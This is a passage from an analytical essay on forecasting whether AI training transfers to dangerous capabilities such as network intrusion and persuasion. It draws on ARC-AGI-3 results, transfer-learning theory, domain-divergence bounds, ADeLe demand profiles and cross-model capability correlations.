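Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25 percent for the level. Later levels count for more. Humans can solve every game.

The scores rose steeply within six months. All the figures below come from the test's plain official setup and from games that ARC Prize keeps private. The Opus 5 figure is the official one cited in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

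| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

This is hard to explain on the local view, because the games were meant to resemble nothing in a model's training. ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even when they won. But in a second setup that gave it better memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Squaring the ratio accounts for some of the rise, but probably not most of it. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so the gains must come largely from games that earlier models did not understand.

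A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves, and it affects the score a great deal. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored as high as 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. Many reports compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

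Whether this means that engineers supplied the intelligence, as a sceptic might think, depends on what the harness adds. In July OpenAI reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. The earlier scores were lower partly because the model was forgetting.

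A harness that people write with particular games in mind can fail to help on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. This is the pattern Chollet described in 2019, in which human effort produces skill at one task that doesn't carry over to others.

A developer could also prepare a model for the test by generating many similar puzzles, having the model solve them, and training it on the solutions that a program confirms. The hidden puzzles would then closely resemble ones the model had practised on. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred in its reasoning to the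 colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. They say they can't tell how much this helped.

ARC Prize made the private games of the third version differ from the public ones and from one another, which makes this kind of preparation harder but doesn't rule it out. The public games had been available for months, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. Even so, a model that practised on imitations and then mastered private games with different mechanics would have generalised beyond Chollet's local level.

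Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by all of a system's priors and experience, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken inside each game. A model could match a person's score after reading more than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the whole series, finds systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differs more than a thousandfold. Chollet can therefore consistently say that Astra is highly skilled but not very intelligent in his sense. But someone forecasting danger cares about the skill, because a break-in does the same harm even if the attacker learned inefficiently.

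*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also suggests that the series may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. That would limit what either the early failures or Astra's success can show about how well models generalise to other tasks. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The result makes it hard to maintain that competence stops at the edge of the training data, but competence may still weaken with distance from it.

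### What the view predicts

Before Astra, Chollet and his colleagues had stated two conditions under which current methods can reliably automate a field: the model's pretraining covers the field well, and something can check its answers. They thought a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not. Their conditions lead to different forecasts for hacking and persuasion. Pretraining covers both, but only hacking is easy to check, since a computer can tell whether an attack worked. If the local view is right, hacking should improve quickly wherever developers train models on it or on very similar work. Persuasion should lag until somebody finds an easy way to score it, however good models become at programming.

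The view also predicts that models will score low on each new kind of test at first, and that scores will rise once developers have had time to collect similar tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started low. A high score from an existing model on a format that no developer had seen would be strong evidence against the view.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) makes it possible to examine the same thing within a single system. It gives an agent a long stream of ARC tasks and separates improvement on kinds of task the agent has seen before from improvement on similar kinds it hasn't. The local view predicts large gains on the familiar kinds and small gains on the new ones, which should shrink further as the new kinds become less similar. If experience with one kind of task helped about equally with all the others, the view would be wrong about how these systems learn.

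## The view that carry-over follows shared skills, not subject matter

The idea of identical elements comes from the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth. In their time, schools taught Latin and mathematics partly in the hope of strengthening pupils' attention and reasoning in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, reported experiments that gave this hope little support. They concluded that practice at one task improves performance on another only where the two have particular parts in common.

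In one series, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They improved less on larger rectangles, triangles and circles than on the practised rectangles. The gains generally shrank as size and shape differed more from those used in training, except for the very largest areas. Results also varied greatly between people. In a similar experiment, one man's total error on triangles fell by more than half after he had practised on rectangles, while another's more than doubled. Thorndike and Woodworth reasoned that if practice strengthened some general power of judgement, everyone who practised should have improved fairly evenly.

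In another experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy with other letter pairs rose most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. Eight unpractised people took some of the same tests twice, which let Thorndike and Woodworth roughly estimate how much people improve just by repeating a test.

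An element could also be a piece of knowledge. One woman began with little idea of how big a square centimetre was, and her estimates of four small areas were off by an average of 22.7 square centimetres. Her average error fell to 8.8 after she looked at sample areas for two minutes, and to 6.0 after 28 rounds of practice with rectangles. Most of her improvement came from learning the size of a square centimetre, which applies to any shape. Hanson's argument depends on the pieces of a skill being roughly equal in value, which they plainly weren't in her case.

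Thorndike and Woodworth found that gains faded as tasks became less similar to the training, which seems to support the local view. Their explanation was that less similar tasks have fewer parts in common with the training. If so, a task in a remote subject should still benefit when it shares a large part with the training. How far skill carries over then depends on how widely useful the shared parts are. Working out why something failed, for example, helps with many more tasks than noticing the letter *s*.

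### Breaking a dangerous task into parts

To apply this to AI, a forecaster lists the component skills of the target domain and asks which of them the source domain trains. The table gives a rough example, with software repair as the source domain and network intrusion as the target.

| Component of a network intrusion | Does software repair train it? |
|---|---|
| Reading unfamiliar code | Yes |
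| Debugging | Yes: both jobs involve working out why a program behaves as it does |
| Using tools | Mostly: the commands and programs overlap |
| Carrying out long plans | Depends on how long the training tasks are |
| Recovering from errors | Partly: a failed repair is usually visible and harmless, which a failed intrusion may not be |
| Specialist exploitation technique | Very little |

Most of these skills are ordinary engineering, so this view predicts substantial carry-over to hacking, with the last row as the main obstacle.

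An influence operation, an organised attempt to change what a population believes or does, requires a different mix of skills: fluent writing in different voices, a good model of what people believe and want, knowledge of a particular community, long-range planning, and some way of judging what worked. Software repair exercises the planning and perhaps the habit of revising a failed approach, but it gives little practice in judging what worked, which is much harder for persuasion than for code. Much of the writing skill comes from pretraining. The view therefore predicts some carry-over from programming to persuasion, but only through the skills they share.

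Some of the shared skills have improved together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared transcripts of 31 failed attempts by an early GPT-4 with 32 attempts by the later o1. o1 was much better at using tools and adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 often repeated actions that had failed. Models still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information, and both situations are common in influence work. The comparison is now old, but supporting this view takes evidence of this kind, which scores each skill separately.

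### The arithmetic of chained tasks

The earlier example of a twenty-step attack follows a general formula. If all *n* steps of a task must succeed, and each does so with probability *r* whatever happened in the others, then:

probability of completing the task = *r*ⁿ

The number of steps at which the system has an even chance of finishing is ln 0.5 / ln *r*.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Length completed half the time |
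|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | about 7 steps |
| 0.97 | 37.7% | about 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | about 69 steps |

A tester who gave the first model ten attempts at a 32-step intrusion would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing no successes. With the second model, that chance is about 1 percent. The tester could therefore mistake a modest gain per step for a new capability. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about progress in general: when steps are already fairly reliable, small gains in accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

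Recovery from error has an especially large effect. If a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time can detect a failure, undo it and retry once with the same odds, its reliability per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. Its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3.4 to 72.5 percent, although it is no better at any step on the first try. A developer who trains a model to recover from failed software repairs may therefore add more to its hacking ability than one would predict from a list of hacking techniques. The calculation assumes that mistakes can be undone, which isn't true of a mistake that alerts a defender.

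The steps needn't be equally hard. Suppose 31 of them are ordinary engineering and one requires a specialist technique that works only 10 percent of the time. Raising the success rate on each ordinary step from 90 to 99 percent raises the overall chance of success from 0.4 to 7.3 percent. Making those steps perfect would raise it only to 10 percent. But if the ordinary steps are at 99 percent and a little targeted training, or help from a human expert, raises the weak step to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to 66 percent. A model that scores low on the whole task may therefore lack only one skill.

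### When steps are not independent

All these figures assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is probably false. Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a continuous version of this assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a person. Every agent therefore has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Tasks it completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as that. METR had found them to be between a quarter and a sixth as long.

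Ord has since abandoned the hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his new conclusion, that the risk of failure "systematically" declines as a task goes on, but argues that the data can't show this either. When tasks differ in difficulty, the agent fails the hard ones early, so most of the attempts still running are on easy ones. The average failure rate then falls even if the rate within each task never changes. Researchers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to tell the two explanations apart.

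The difference matters when forecasting danger. Suppose a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time against half of all networks and 81 percent of the time against the other half. Its average is 90 percent, but it completes about 36 percent of 32-step intrusions, more than ten times the rate the simple formula gives for 90 percent. Nearly all of its successes are against the easier networks, so an attacker who could identify and target those networks would succeed more often.

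*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed. It reports that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the failures. Arithmetic based on independent errors is therefore a good reason to expect sudden rises in test scores, but a poor way to calculate the odds of a particular attack.

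### Demand profiles

Comparing tasks by the skills they require means measuring how much of each skill a task needs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called ADeLe, which gives each task a demand profile made up of ratings on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover knowledge of broad fields. Another rates how unusual the task is, because a model may have memorised a familiar one.

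The last scale, volume, reflects how long a competent person would need to finish the task. It separates long tasks from deep ones. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require any more mathematics.

Each scale has a written rubric with three examples for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people agreed on.

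Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate against the demand level and fit a curve. The model's score is the level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of answering correctly. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding harder questions to the test would lower its average mark but shouldn't change this score.

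Comparing the two profiles gives a simple forecast. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low, making that the weak step. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question.

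The scores below are AUROCs. If we randomly pick one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text, read by a language model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
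| An average of numerical codes for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The last predictor relies most on subject matter, because the words in a question mostly show what it is about. On new benchmarks it did no better than guessing, while the demand ratings kept much of their accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for the shared-skills view, but averaging words is a crude measure of subject matter, and the predictor that used the full text did much better.

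Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports an accuracy of about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o's 0.88 is an AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of forecasts that were right. The figures were lower for the strong models that matter most here. For o1, the strongest model tested, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for strong models to fail.

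One of their findings bears directly on persuasion. Models that reason at length before answering did better at inferring what other people think, as well as at logic and mathematics. This would make sense if social judgement and mathematics share some reasoning skill. But only about 300 questions tested the ability to infer what others think, and that ability is very different from being able to change someone's mind.

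The method has not yet been seriously tested on dangerous tasks. Few of the questions required an agent to act over many steps, and the ADeLe Team, who maintain the method, acknowledge that the first version predates much more powerful models and agents. Even a better version would start from the measured abilities of an existing model. It might let a developer estimate hacking skill from harmless tests, but forecasting before training also requires knowing which abilities the training will raise, and by how much.

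### Choosing the parts afterwards

Critics can fairly object that shared skills can explain any result after the fact. Someone who already knows whether a programming model became good at hacking can point to a skill the two have in common if it did, or to a skill the model lacked if it didn't. Thorndike and Woodworth are open to this objection, since they named the shared letters and eye movements after seeing which tests had improved. They called their experiments "rough" and hoped that later ones would detect exactly which elements had changed.

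The obvious remedy is to settle the list of component skills beforehand. The lack of a list set in advance is the ADeLe Team's main argument against inferring capabilities from patterns in test scores, a method that has found one, two or three underlying capabilities depending on which models and tests the researchers included. The team set its own scales before anyone used them to predict results on held-out benchmarks. A forecaster could do the same for hacking by publishing the component skills, the model's reliability at each and the predicted success rate before anyone runs the full test.

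This answers the charge of hindsight, but it doesn't show that the scales correspond to real components of capability. The ADeLe Team report that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers fit the predictor to actual results, and Zhou and colleagues got comparable accuracy from only six of them. If quite different lists predict about equally well, the abilities on them may rise and fall together, as they would if the general view were right. Forecasters could still use the scales in that case, but it would be a problem for a developer who hopes to leave out one component and keep the rest, because that plan only works if the components are distinct.

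### Wholes that differ from their parts

A system might also have every component skill and still fail to combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that a model has to recognise that a task combines several skills and match each skill to the right step. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls rapidly over long sequences even when every step is simple, often because the model makes mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but they are still worse at finishing the whole sequence than at doing the individual steps.

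*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) treats each piece of text as requiring a handful of skills drawn at random from a large set. That may be a reasonable simplification for ordinary text, but the skills needed for an intrusion are not a random draw. An intrusion may require one rare technique at a particular point, and a model's competence at typical combinations of skills is weak evidence that it can carry out that technique when needed.

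Defenders of the view can reply that combining skills is itself a measurable skill. If a model's reliability per step implies that it will finish 38 percent of 32-step engineering tasks but it finishes 10 percent, its success rate is about a quarter of the predicted rate. A forecaster could apply the same correction to intrusions of similar length. This would work only if the correction were about the same in both domains. If it varied unpredictably between domains, the forecaster would have to run the dangerous test to find it, and measuring the component skills would be of little use.

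A model can also do better on a whole task than its individual skills suggest, because one skill may substitute for another. A model that reads code poorly might learn the same thing by running the program and watching what it does. If either method would be enough and each has an independent 30 percent chance of working, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one works. A weak step limits performance only when the model can't find a way around it, and Barnett and Gillen expect systems that can do original science to be able to find ways around obstacles. For very capable systems, the shared-skills view may therefore resemble the general one.

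### Separating it from the other two views

The three views give different forecasts when the test closest to the training in subject matter is not the closest in skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on engineering projects with hundreds of steps, then tests it on short factual questions about computer security and on a long simulated negotiation in which early plans usually fail. The questions are closer in subject, but the negotiation uses more of the practised skills. The local view predicts a larger gain on the questions, while the shared-skills view predicts a larger gain on the negotiation, at least in the parts that depend on planning and recovering from failed plans. The general view predicts a gain on both, provided the training was hard enough to require real problem-solving.

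The shared-skills view also predicts the order in which capabilities appear. The parts of hacking that resemble ordinary software work should improve first, and specialist exploitation later. Researchers can test this by measuring hacking sub-skills separately. In persuasion, a model should learn to write a convincing message well before it can run a long campaign, because its training may not have taught it to tell whether a campaign is working.

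## Can closeness between domains be measured before training?

On two of the three views, carry-over depends on how close the domains are, either in subject or in skills. A developer who holds one of these views would want to know how close hacking or persuasion is to the planned training. Demand profiles are one attempt to measure this by rating the tasks. Other researchers have computed closeness from samples of each domain's data, from a model that has already learned the source domain, or from the scores of many models on both domains.

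### A bound from the data

The standard theory comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It deals with classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. A developer trains a classifier on labelled examples from the source domain and wants to know how often it will be wrong in the target domain, where the only examples are unlabelled. Ben-David and colleagues proved that

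target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + *λ*

Each error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong in that domain. The divergence *d* is based on how often two classifiers of the same kind disagree with each other. It is twice the largest gap, across all such pairs, between their disagreement rates on source and target examples, so it runs from 0 to 2. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that kind could achieve. It is large when the two domains require incompatible rules.

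The proof compares the trained classifier with the joint classifier, the one that achieves *λ*. In the target domain, the trained classifier can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree at most ½*d* more often in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most the sum of its source error, ½*d*, and *λ*, which is the joint classifier's total error across the two domains.

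Finding the exact value of *d* usually takes too much computation, so researchers use a proxy. They mix unlabelled examples from both domains, train a classifier to tell which domain each came from, and measure its error rate *e*:

*d* ≈ 2(1 − 2*e*)

If the classifier can only guess, *e* is 0.5 and *d* is 0. If it never makes a mistake, *d* is 2.

Suppose a developer collects records of software repairs and of network intrusions, and a simple classifier tells them apart with 5 percent error. Then *d* is 1.8 and ½*d* is 0.9, so the bound exceeds 0.9 if the model makes any mistakes on software repair. Such a bound is almost useless, because random guessing between two equally common answers gives an error of only 0.5. The bound can fall below 0.5 only if the classifier confuses the domains more than a quarter of the time. Most domains with separate names are probably easier to tell apart than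 that.

The true divergence may be even larger. The proxy is too low whenever a better classifier could have separated the domains more cleanly, and separating domains is a weaker test than comparing every pair of classifiers. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues warned in an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, that the proxy does not give a valid upper limit on target error.

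### The term that needs target labels

The divergence compares only the inputs, so it can miss differences in the right answers. For example, two identical collections of programs could be labelled differently, one by whether the code runs correctly and the other by whether an attacker could exploit it. Because the collections are identical, *d* would be 0, but a model that had learned to spot broken code might be poor at spotting exploitable code. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states more generally that a model may adapt badly even when the divergence is zero.

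The bound accounts for this through *λ*, but estimating *λ* requires labelled examples from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues observe that a developer with enough of those would not need to adapt a classifier from another domain. Researchers therefore usually assume that *λ* is small. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) cautions against ignoring *λ*, especially when training deliberately makes the two domains look alike to the model, because this changes *λ* as well as *d*.

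In one example from the earlier paper, the task was to label the grammatical role of each word, with newspaper text as the source domain and biomedical abstracts as the target. Ben-David and colleagues represented the words in three ways and measured the divergence between the domains for each.

| Representation of the words | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
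| Random combinations of the features | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Combinations chosen to link words that behave alike in both domains | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations made the domains look nearly identical by mixing up the information needed for the task, and the target error more than doubled. With the original features, the domains were almost as far apart as the measure allows, yet the model labelled three-quarters of the words correctly. A forecaster who looked only at the divergence would have wrongly expected the random combinations to transfer better.

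### Why distance can't show that a model is incapable

The same theory gives a bound in the other direction. A lemma in Ben-David and colleagues' 2009 paper implies that source error and target error differ by at most ½*d* + *λ*, and therefore that

target error ≥ source error − ½*d* − *λ*

This is the direction that matters for safety, because assurance that a model can't hack requires a guarantee that its error on hacking tasks will be high. Greater distance weakens that guarantee. Suppose the source error is 5 percent and *λ* is 0. The target error must be exactly 5 percent if *d* is also 0, but it can be anything from 0 to 95 percent if *d* is 1.8, so the model may be nearly perfect at the distant task.

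The formula only subtracts from the source error, so the minimum target error it guarantees can never be higher than the source error. The bound therefore can't show that a model is incapable in the target domain if the model does well in the source domain, however close the two domains are. It can show this when the model does badly in a domain close to the target. For example, if a model is wrong 45 percent of the time in a domain with a divergence of 0.2 from the target, and *λ* is 0.05, its target error must be at least 30 percent. Evaluators would learn more about safety from a model's failures on harmless tasks that closely resemble hacking than from its success on tasks that don't.

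A large *λ* could also guarantee that a classifier with a low source error has a high target error. By definition, no classifier of the given kind has source and target errors that add up to less than *λ*. If *λ* were 0.6, a classifier with a source error of 0.05 would have a target error of at least 0.55. But this would mean that no system of that kind could be good at both tasks. That is hard to believe of language models and hacking, because a large model can recognise which kind of task it has been given and handle each differently.

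The upper bound on a classifier's error rises with the divergence and *λ*, but the error itself can stay the same. The theorem therefore shows only that the classifier *might* generalise less as they grow. People often draw a stronger conclusion. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) interprets the bound as meaning that the classifier will generalise less, which is a reasonable expectation in many cases but does not follow from the theorem.

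The theorem also doesn't fit dangerous capabilities well, because it covers classifiers with a fixed set of possible rules, whereas breaking into a network takes many actions and has many possible solutions. It still gives a reason not to infer safety from the distance between domains, but its formula does not apply to a language model's hacking score.

### Distance as a rough guide

Distance can be useful for ranking domains even when the bound is too loose to be informative. Ben-David and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics. They trained classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with clothing as the target. Classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above a half, so the bound was too loose to show how large the error would be.

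Reviews suit the method because one rule, counting the words of praise and complaint, works for all of them. Ben-David and colleagues could therefore treat *λ* as negligible. Assuming *λ* is negligible for software repair and persuasion would be much riskier, because nobody knows whether one set of skills is enough for both.

Pretraining causes another difficulty because divergence depends on the proportion of text that resembles the target domain, while what a model learns also depends on the amount. Suppose 1 percent of a training corpus is security text exactly like the target domain, and the other 99 percent is perfectly distinguishable from it. The divergence between the whole corpus and the target is then 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. But if the corpus contains ten trillion words, the model has trained on a hundred billion words of that security text.

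A small amount of training on the target domain can also make the distance between domains irrelevant. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how best to weight source and target examples when a developer has some of each. In an illustration based roughly on the review data, they calculated that a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples would do best to ignore the source data, however much there was. Their classifiers were very simple, so that number doesn't apply to language models. But a forecast based on distance from the original training could quickly become obsolete if someone added a few thousand hacking exercises to the training data.

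They also proved a version of the bound for several source domains, which uses the divergence between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources. The mixture can be closer to the target than any of its parts. For example, programming, network administration and logic puzzles together may resemble hacking more than programming alone does. Measuring the target's distance from each part of a model's training separately could therefore overstate its distance from the training as a whole.

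Unlike *d*, optimal-transport distance can keep growing once two domains are perfectly distinguishable. It treats each domain as a set of points in a space where similar examples lie close together, and calculates the least work needed to turn one set into the other, counting both how much must move and how far. *d* might be at its maximum both between programs in two different languages and between programs and sermons, but the transport distance would probably be larger for programs and sermons. The result depends on how the researcher places texts in the space, since a hacking manual might end up near other manuals under one method and near the software it describes under another. Bounds based on transport distance also have the same two-sided form, so a larger distance again widens the range of possible target errors.

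### Scores from a trained model

A second group of measures uses a model that has already learned the source domain. One is LEEP (Log Expected Empirical Prediction), which Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) designed to predict how well a classifier will adapt to a new set of labels. The researcher runs the target examples through the source model once, without changing it, and checks how informative its outputs are about the correct target labels.

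The formula, which *A Multi-Stage Attentive Transfer Learning Framework for Improving COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2021) also uses, is

LEEP = average over examples *i* of log [Σ over *z* of *P*(*yᵢ* | *z*) × *N*(*xᵢ*)*z*]

Here *xᵢ* is a target example, *yᵢ* is its correct target label and *z* is a source label. *N*(*xᵢ*)*z* is the probability the source model assigns to *z* for *xᵢ*. *P*(*yᵢ* | *z*) is the probability of *yᵢ* given *z*, which the researcher estimates from the target examples.

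Suppose a source model labels code as buggy or clean, and the new task is to label it vulnerable or harmless. Half of the target examples are vulnerable. The model gives each of these an 80 percent chance of being buggy, and gives each harmless example a 20 percent chance. In this data, the label "buggy" then goes with "vulnerable" 80 percent of the time and "clean" goes with it 20 percent of the time. For a vulnerable example, the probability of the correct label is

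0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The harmless examples give the same figure, so the LEEP score is the natural logarithm of 0.68, or about −0.39. A source model whose answers were unrelated to vulnerability would score −0.69, and a perfectly informative one would score 0. The old labels therefore help somewhat with the new task.

Nguyen and colleagues found that LEEP predicted both how accurate models became after transfer and how quickly they learned, even with small or unbalanced sets of target data. When they moved models from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to the smaller CIFAR100 collection, LEEP's correlation with actual accuracy was up to 30 percent better, in relative terms, than that of the best competing measure. This shows that a calculation requiring little compute can help to choose between image classifiers, but predicting whether a programming model can plan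 an intrusion is a very different task.

LEEP estimates how well a model will do after further training on the target task, whereas carry-over, as defined here, is what the model gains without that training. A high score would be a useful warning about a model that outsiders can retrain, because they might cheaply teach it to hack, but a low score wouldn't show that the unmodified model can't hack. The COVID-19 paper points out that LEEP only applies when the source data has labels. Its example of a more direct check is to train the same network on the target task with and without the source training and compare the results, which takes more work because it requires training on the target task twice.

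Two other scores relax some of these requirements. LogME, which doesn't need source labels, takes a model's internal numerical description of each target example and calculates how well a simple linear rule based on these descriptions would account for the target labels. Task2Vec passes each task's data through a fixed reference network and records how sensitive the network's performance is to each parameter. This produces a list of numbers for each task, and tasks with similar lists should require similar features. A developer could compare tasks this way before training a new model, but the comparison reflects which features are useful to the reference network, and a much stronger model might solve the same tasks differently.

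### Gradients and influence

A developer can look more directly at what training would change. The gradient of a model's loss (a numerical measure of its error) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. If *g*S and *g*T are the gradients for source and target examples and *η* is the size of a training step, one small step on the source examples changes the target loss by approximately

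−*η* × (*g*S · *g*T)

When the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step also reduces the target loss. The step increases the target loss when the gradients point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect on it when they are at right angles.

This measure is closer than the others to what a software company needs. Before paying for post-training, the company could compute its pretrained model's gradients on a few repair tasks and a few hacking tasks, and see whether they overlap. But the formula holds only for a small step, and post-training involves many steps, over which the gradients will change. Two tasks might overlap strongly at first because both reward tidy use of the command line, then stop overlapping once the model has learned that. Or they might overlap only later, if a model has to become fairly good at repairing software before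 its skills help with hacking. The target loss may also be a poor guide to capability, because a model can get better at predicting the text of an attack without being able to carry one out.

Influence measures estimate how a model's loss on a target example would change if a particular training example had counted for slightly more or less, using the gradients of both and the curvature of the loss around the trained model. Adding up the estimates for all the software repair examples might suggest how much that domain contributed to the model's answers about security. But the calculation requires large approximations for a big network, and it is most reliable for small changes, not for removing an entire domain. The rest of the training data might also teach the same skill. If ten documents all explain one technique, each may have almost no influence alone, even though removing all ten would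 stop the model from learning it.

Both methods need examples from the target domain and a way to score the model on them, which are again easier to get for hacking than for persuasion.

### A general factor across models

The third group of measures compares the scores of many finished models, without using their training data. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, a general factor may account for much of the variation. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such a factor in the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not been trained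 to chat, the figure was 78.3 percent.

Ren and colleagues then compared each chat model's position on this scale with its results on safety tests. Scores on about half of these tests largely tracked general capability. The paper's title refers to the risk that developers will present higher scores on such tests as progress on safety when they have only built a more capable model.

In the result most relevant to hacking, Ren and colleagues measured knowledge that could help in cyberattacks and found that it rose strongly with general capability. They scored less hazardous knowledge as safer, and this safety score had a correlation of −0.86 with capability. The correlation was about the same for biological weapons, at −0.875, and slightly weaker for chemical weapons. But the test measures only what a model knows about attacks.

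Tests of what models tend to do gave different results. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, was only weakly related to capability, and more capable models resisted somewhat less. Scores on a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, but higher scores didn't mean that models behaved better in other tests. The general factor therefore mainly reflects capability rather than propensity. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which tests would track capability, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of carry-over based on subject matter alone.

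These figures are now old, and the weakest chat models had around half a billion parameters while the strongest had more than a hundred billion. Almost any two tests of ability would rank such a mixed group similarly, just as almost any two school exams would if the candidates ranged from six-year-olds to university students. The correlation between hacking and other skills could be much lower among the best models.

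*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) lists coding and cyber capability estimates for 23 models released between early 2025 and early 2026. The two sets of estimates have a correlation of about 0.88 across all 23 models, but between 0.66 and 0.74 within each group of models released in the same half-year. Some of this drop is expected, because the models in each group are more alike and measurement error matters more. But some of the overall correlation comes from newer models being better at both coding and cyber.

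### Predicting hacking from other work

The October study was about comparing models that get nearly everything right on a test, when their scores can't show which is strongest. Researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations asked whether the way a model solves easy tasks reveals how well it will do on hard ones. This is a different problem from carry-over, but they then tested whether the method worked between domains.

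The researchers grouped models by half-year and used each group to predict the capabilities of the next. The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cyber. In each domain, they excluded as easy any task that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved. They measured each new model's capability on the remaining tasks, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in task difficulty.

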